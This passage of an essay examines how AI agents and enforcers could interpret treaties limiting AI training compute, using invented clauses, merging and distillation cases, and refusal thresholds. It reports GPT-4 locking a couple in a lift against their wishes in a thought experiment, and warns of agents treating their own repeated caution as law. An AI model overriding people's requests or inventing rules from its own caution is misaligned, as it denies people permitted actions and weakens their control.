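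An enforcer that works by predicting a tribunal's decisions has nothing left to predict once it is given the authority to replace that tribunal. H. L. A. Hart made a similar objection to the theory that law is a prediction of what courts will do, since a judge who is deciding a case cannot be predicting that same decision. The enforcer could instead estimate what a human tribunal would have decided, which is a usable standard while such tribunals still hear cases. If they stop, later versions of the enforcer will have to learn mainly from the verdicts of earlier versions.

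### Is machine interpretation a category error?

Catanzaro argues in *The Dead Law Theory* that machine interpretation is a category error that no gain in accuracy could fix. A language model generates text by predicting which tokens (words or pieces of words) are likely to come next. It manipulates symbols without access to their meaning, and in Catanzaro's view no amount of symbol manipulation produces meaning. The argument resembles the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook.

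Catanzaro mainly targets originalism, an American theory that a legal text keeps the meaning its words had when it was written. If interpreting a text only means finding out how its words were used in the past, Catanzaro argues, originalists have no good reason to reject an algorithm that measures usage. The same argument partly applies to treaty law, as when the World Court asked in 1952 what "dispute" had meant in 1787 and 1836. But Article 31 also requires judgments about purpose, good faith and what the parties later agreed, which are not measurements of usage. Only the claim about symbols and meaning applies to every step of the Vienna rules.

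Philosophers have argued over that claim for decades. Bianchi and Zarbiyev's use of Wittgenstein suggests that if words get their meaning from how a community uses them, what matters is whether a machine can take part in that practice, not whether it has an inner grasp of the words. They retell the philosopher Hubert Schwyzer's story about a traveller in an imaginary country who sees two men moving chess pieces by the usual rules. The men are priests performing a rite to learn whether the harvest will be good. The rite and the game have the same rules for moving the pieces but play different parts in people's lives. A machine could likewise go through every element of Article 31 without its output counting as interpretation, but the output might begin to count if governments argued with it, corrected it and relied on it.

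A lawyer could also set aside the philosophical question, because the Vienna rules do not require the interpreter to understand anything and the parties may bind themselves to whatever method they like. Two states could agree to settle a boundary by tossing a coin, and the result would bind them although nobody would call the coin an interpreter. This reply works, but a party cannot argue that a coin landed wrongly in the way it can argue that an interpreter misread the treaty. If the enforcer's verdict binds only because the parties agreed to accept it, a state harmed by an obvious misreading has much less to appeal to.

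Catanzaro also warns that AI-generated text is filling the collections that future models will train on, and that the resulting decline will eliminate marginal claims first. Engineers can test this warning, which concerns reliability even though Catanzaro considers reliability irrelevant. If it is correct, the treaty positions of small states would be at particular risk because they appear in few documents. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping official records in the training data and giving them more weight.

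### Objections that apply only to machines

Indeterminacy affects judges and machines alike. Both can also be suspected of starting from the result, and sceptics suspected judges of this long before language models existed. A fair comparison is between the machine and judges as they actually behave, not an ideal judge who always reasons from the sources to the result.

Some objections are specific to machines. Grimmelmann and colleagues cite Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who argues that an AI judge would lack a proper rationale even if it reached the same outcome as a human judge. This is close to Catanzaro's view, and the two are either both right or both wrong. They also cite Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who think that in some contexts the people who exercise judgment should themselves be vulnerable to it. The idea is attractive for juries, whose members could one day be defendants,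 but less so for treaties, because a World Court judge can never be in the position of a state facing sanctions. On the other side, they cite Eugene Volokh, who would treat humans and algorithms as equivalent for the purposes of judging.

A more practical difference is that a model can change much faster than a court. The World Court's judges serve nine-year terms, and elections every three years fill only a third of the seats, so the Court's habits of interpretation usually shift slowly and in public. A developer can replace a model in an afternoon. If the new version gives slightly more weight to a treaty's purpose, it may immediately decide contested clauses differently, even though the parties have neither changed their positions nor amended the treaty.

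## Writing a treaty so that a machine can apply the rules

Because the Vienna rules are only defaults, the parties could define terms, limit the evidence and appoint someone to settle doubts. They could also fix in the treaty how much weight to give its purpose, so that a new version of a model could not increase that weight without anyone noticing.

### What the parties may change

The clauses below are invented, and all assume a treaty that limits how large an AI model a state may train.

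| Kind of clause | Example | Judgment that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | An "operation" is one addition or multiplication, at any level of numerical precision. | Whether a new technique falls within the words |
| Ranking | Where text and purpose conflict, the text prevails. | Whether they conflict |
| Closed evidence | The enforcer may use only the treaty, its annexes and a shared register of signed documents. | What those documents imply |
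| Ordered purposes | Preventing dangerous models comes before spreading the benefits of AI. | How broadly to read the first purpose |
| Prevailing language | The English text prevails as soon as the versions differ. | What the English text means |
| Designated body | The enforcer must follow the rulings of a named tribunal. | Whether a new case resembles a decided one |

A fixed ranking of rules can work as intended and still leave the outcome open. In a dialogue that He and colleagues describe, GPT-4 operated an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which rank protecting people above obeying them. When a couple asked to go to the lobby while the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. The researchers later told it that some time had passed, and it let the couple out under the same ranking because its assessment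 of "harm" had changed and keeping them there now risked doing more harm than good.

*Treaty-Following AI* gives two legal grounds for special interpretation rules. The first is that the Vienna rules are not peremptory norms, the few rules of international law, such as the ban on genocide, that states cannot set aside by agreement. The second is Article 31(4), which the paper reads as letting states specify their own rules of interpretation. That reading stretches the article, which only gives a special meaning to "a term" where the parties intended one. It would support a definition of "training run", but not a clause ranking text above purpose, because such a clause does not give any term a meaning. The first ground is firmer, since states that could have agreed on the answer to a question can also agree on how to find it.

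Drafters can provide that the treaty's interpretation clauses replace Articles 31 to 33 wherever they differ. Otherwise, a government that lost a dispute because of a ranking clause might argue that Article 31(4) does not cover such clauses and that the default rules still apply. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that parties could also agree on additional interpretation rules later. The original treaty would need a clause making such additions binding.

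The paper also suggests different interpretive principles for different parts of a treaty. That seems sensible for AI, since a numerical limit could be read strictly by its text and a broad duty of safety according to its purpose. The paper also proposes letting a treaty define "subsequent practice" as mainly the practice of other treaty-following agents, so that their readings converge. This is riskier, because it would invite agents to treat their own repeated caution as settled law.

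### Four training runs and a merger

Suppose a treaty contains this invented clause: "No party may conduct a training run above 10²⁶ operations." In a training run, computers repeatedly adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The limit is within the range of real proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements on AI. Strict limits on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and four of the proposals set no number.

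A state trains four models with 4 × 10²⁵ operations each. It then merges them into one model by averaging their parameters, which takes very little computing. The four runs together used 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

The ordinary meaning favours the state. Engineers would usually count four runs, each at 40 per cent of the limit, and would probably not call the averaging a training run, because the model learns nothing from data while it is averaged. Suppose another article requires parties to report "the total operations used to develop each model". This context could show either that the negotiators knew how to count by model and chose not to in the limit, or that they cared about models and not runs.

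The treaty's purpose appears to support the opposite reading. The aim stated in the preamble is to prevent models too powerful for anyone to control, and the number of training runs used to make such a model should not matter to that aim. But a merged model may be much less capable than one trained in a single run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The argument from purpose therefore depends on testing the merged model, which the clause does not provide for.

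The principle of effectiveness does not settle the question, because the clause would still restrict single runs even if it did not cover merged models. Good faith might settle it if the state had divided one project into four to avoid the limit. Bad faith would be harder to find if four ministries had trained the models for their own reasons and merged them later. There is no later practice, and the drafting record does not mention merging. This leaves wording that suggests the state complied and a purpose that suggests a breach, and Article 31 does not rank one above the other.

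Treaty-following agents would not necessarily prevent the merger. If four agents each trained one model, each could correctly conclude that its own run was lawful. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that agents working in a team may each treat an unlawful result as another agent's fault. The agents would need a shared record of operations and an instruction to consider the combined result.

### Adding up related runs

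The parties could replace the clause with this one, also invented:

"No party may create a model whose counted operations exceed 10²⁶. Counted operations are those used to train the model and every earlier model whose parameters it incorporates, whether by merging, averaging or further training."

The merged model now has 1.6 × 10²⁶ counted operations, which is 60 per cent over the limit, so creating it is a breach. The enforcer doesn't need to consider the preamble or the state's motives. Without the change from "conduct a training run" to "create a model", the averaging might still not count as a prohibited act.

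European law already has a similar rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate training compute under the EU's AI Act. When a developer merges or averages models, or starts training from an existing one, the compute used to train the earlier parameters counts towards the total.

The enforcer still has to find out how many operations the state used. The European Commission gives a formula for estimating this from the hardware:

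C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the average share of that speed in use. Suppose a state runs 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, for 100 days. If U is 55 per cent, the total is 9.4 × 10²⁵ operations and the run is lawful. If U is 60 per cent, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁶ and the run is a breach. The guidelines accept estimates within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer that reported 8 × 10²⁵ could therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10²⁶. A treaty needs a rule for such cases, for instance that the upper end of the range counts.

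Splitting a project also makes it easier to hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would complete one of the four runs in about 117 days. A state could perhaps hide one run at a slightly smaller site and declare the other three. The enforcer's total would then be too low, even if it added up the declared runs correctly.

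### The fifth model

Now suppose the state leaves the four models separate, has them answer millions of questions, and trains a fifth model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Training the fifth model takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Because the fifth model incorporates none of the earlier models' parameters, only those operations count, and they are half the limit, although training all five models took 2.1 × 10²⁶.

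The redraft does not cover this case, and it may also have weakened the argument from purpose. The new clause lists merging, averaging and further training, so the state's lawyers can argue that the negotiators left out distillation deliberately. That argument would have been harder to make under the original clause, which listed nothing.

The European Commission's guidelines have much the same gap. They do not require developers to count the computing used to train the parent models in distillation. They do include the computing used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, even data the developer discards, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. But publicly accessible data is exempt, so a developer might lower its total by publishing the samples.

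The parties could amend the clause again to count every model whose output the new model learned from. They would then have to decide how to treat the public internet, which contains much text written by earlier models. Counting all those models could put almost any new model over the limit. The Commission exempts public synthetic data partly because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data.

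The redraft also covers conduct the parties may not want to ban. Suppose a health ministry takes a freely available model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and adapts it to read medical scans, using another 6 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.01 × 10²⁶, so the ministry is in breach even though it did only about 6 per cent of the training.

The Commission concluded that a precise, exhaustive list of what to count was not feasible. It instead asks developers, as a general rule, to count all the computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. That rule covers more cases than a list would, but someone has to judge what contributed.

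### A published draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by search or learning methods, and expressly includes fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

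The definition does not mention merging. If a state trained four models with 4 × 10²³ operations each and merged them, the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. One lawyer could call the project a single computational process, and another could call it four lawful runs followed by averaging. The same dispute arises under the invented clause, where the scale is a hundred times larger.

Besides defining "training run", the draft requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for any run above 10²² operations, and such a run may use only techniques on an approved list. An inspector who suspected a plan to merge the models could refuse permission without deciding what "training run" means. The approval requirement makes the treaty easier to enforce, but the inspectors still exercise judgment, and a state can be less sure that it may do whatever the text does not forbid.

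Scher and colleagues' draft agreement has two other provisions that would help a machine. Models that existed before the agreement have their own limit of 10²³ operations for further training, so nobody has to add up their earlier operations. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence, so the enforcer doesn't have to investigate motive. It expressly forbids parties to split up a group of chips to avoid declaring it, and the drafters could add a similar rule for training runs.

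### From a probability to a decision

If a definition leaves doubt, a treaty-following agent's decision depends on its threshold of acceptable legal risk. *Treaty-Following AI* does not propose a number. One way to choose one is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the planned act is a breach, B the cost of committing a breach, and R the cost of refusing to do something lawful. The agent should refuse when the expected cost of acting is greater than that of refusing:

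p × B > (1 − p) × R, which is the same as p > R / (R + B).

If a breach is 19 times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold for refusing is a 1/20, or 5 per cent, probability of a breach. If punishing a state that complied is four times as bad as letting a breach go unpunished, an enforcer should punish only when the probability of a breach is above 80 per cent.

Suppose both machines give a 40 per cent probability that merging the four models breaches the original clause. The agent refuses to merge them, but if somebody merges them anyway, the enforcer imposes no penalty. A government could exploit this gap by secretly setting its own agent's threshold at 75 per cent.

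For that reason, the choice should not be left to each government. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions that the treaty, an arbitral body or some other text could define the acceptable risk. A number in the treaty is the easiest to check. It could vary with the harm at stake, making agents more cautious about an attack on a power grid than about a late report. An arbitral body could adjust the number with experience, but the parties would then be accepting a level of caution they had not negotiated.

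A common threshold also works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If a tribunal would find a breach in 20 per cent of the cases that the model rates at 4 per cent, the agent will accept far more risk than the parties intended. Engineers can check the probabilities only once a tribunal has decided enough cases to compare with them.

Small risks also add up. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that a single agent will make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. If an agent made 100,000 and other parties disputed 1 per cent of them, there would be 1,000 disputes a year, or nearly three a day. Spending an hour on each would take a lawyer more than half a working year, and a government might have hundreds of agents. If the agent had accurately rated the risk of breach at 4 per cent in each of those 1,000 decisions, a 5 per cent threshold would have allowed them all, and about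 40 would have been breaches.

Other governments may dispute an agent's correct decisions and leave wrong ones undisputed. They will seldom complain that an agent was too cautious, and they cannot dispute a breach they have not noticed. If they dispute 1 per cent of decisions, the error rate could therefore be well above or below 1 per cent.

### Rulings that bind the machine

The parties could appoint a tribunal to settle disputes and require every agent and enforcer to follow its rulings. No tribunal could hear 1,000 cases a year from each agent, but many of the disputes would raise the same questions. If the 1,000 disputes involved only 20 distinct questions, 20 rulings could resolve them. The machines would still have to decide which disputes raised the same question, and a mistaken ruling would affect every dispute it covered.

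*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases in advance. The parties could submit the case of the fifth model before anyone had trained one, when neither government yet knew which ruling would suit it. Engineers could then test their models against these rulings. The rulings could also expose a disagreement early enough for the negotiators to change the text.

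The tribunal would need to work quickly, because 20,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed complete a run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations in about 59 days, and averaging the finished models takes hardly any time. The treaty should therefore set out what happens while a question is pending. A pause protects the other parties, but it also lets a rival delay a lawful project by disputing it.

The paper acknowledges that a tribunal's rulings may drift from what the parties wanted, and that states may then withdraw. A veto would limit drift but could also block rulings. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, disputes go to an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, and its active decisions require consensus. Either country could apparently block a finding against itself, which would leave an AI enforcer bound by the council with no ruling to follow in the most important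 disputes.

### What detail costs

Vague language often helps negotiators reach agreement. Drafters can accept an ambiguous law more readily, as He and colleagues point out, when each expects its own preferred meaning to prevail. A treaty that listed every way of combining models would remove that ambiguity, and the negotiations might fail over a technique nobody ever used. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that, because machines can read very long texts, treaties could include rules for particular military bases or data centres. But it concedes that some governments have few diplomats to spare, and that longer texts can introduce new ambiguities and conflicts.

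Precise rules also show developers what they have to avoid. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that unambiguous conditions for relaxing an agreement's limits generally do worse at capturing the actual risk. Companies with money at stake would work towards meeting the condition whatever its intent. Precise limits have the same weakness. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they count operations instead.

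That substitute becomes less useful over time, even though it stays just as easy to apply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the size of a training run a proxy for danger and expects it to become insufficient as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁶ operations would produce a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁶ at the start.

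Scher and colleagues deal with this by letting the head of a technical body change the limits immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Finke would go further by having the parties set a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Both proposals keep the treaty up to date, but states would be accepting terms that somebody else will write later.

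A shorter treaty might work better than one meant to cover every technique. It could keep the numerical limit, ban arrangements designed to avoid it, and presume that all models a party trains within twelve months are related unless the party proves otherwise. The enforcer could apply the limit and the presumption, and send claims of evasion or claims that models are unrelated to the tribunal. States would have more to prove, which could be a heavy burden for a government with many independent laboratories.

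Even then, the parties may disagree about the interpretation rules. Suppose their treaty has a ranking clause, which provides that the text prevails where text and purpose conflict. In the dispute over the original clause, one government argues that "training run" plainly means a single run, so text and purpose conflict and the text prevails. The other argues that the phrase is unclear, so there is no conflict and the purpose can help explain it. To choose between them, the enforcer has to interpret the word "conflict". If it uses the Vienna rules, it has to consider the purpose of the ranking clause, and the governments may disagree about that too. A further clause on how to interpret the ranking clause would raise the same difficulty, so the treaty has to give the tribunal the final decision on what the treaty's interpretation rules mean.
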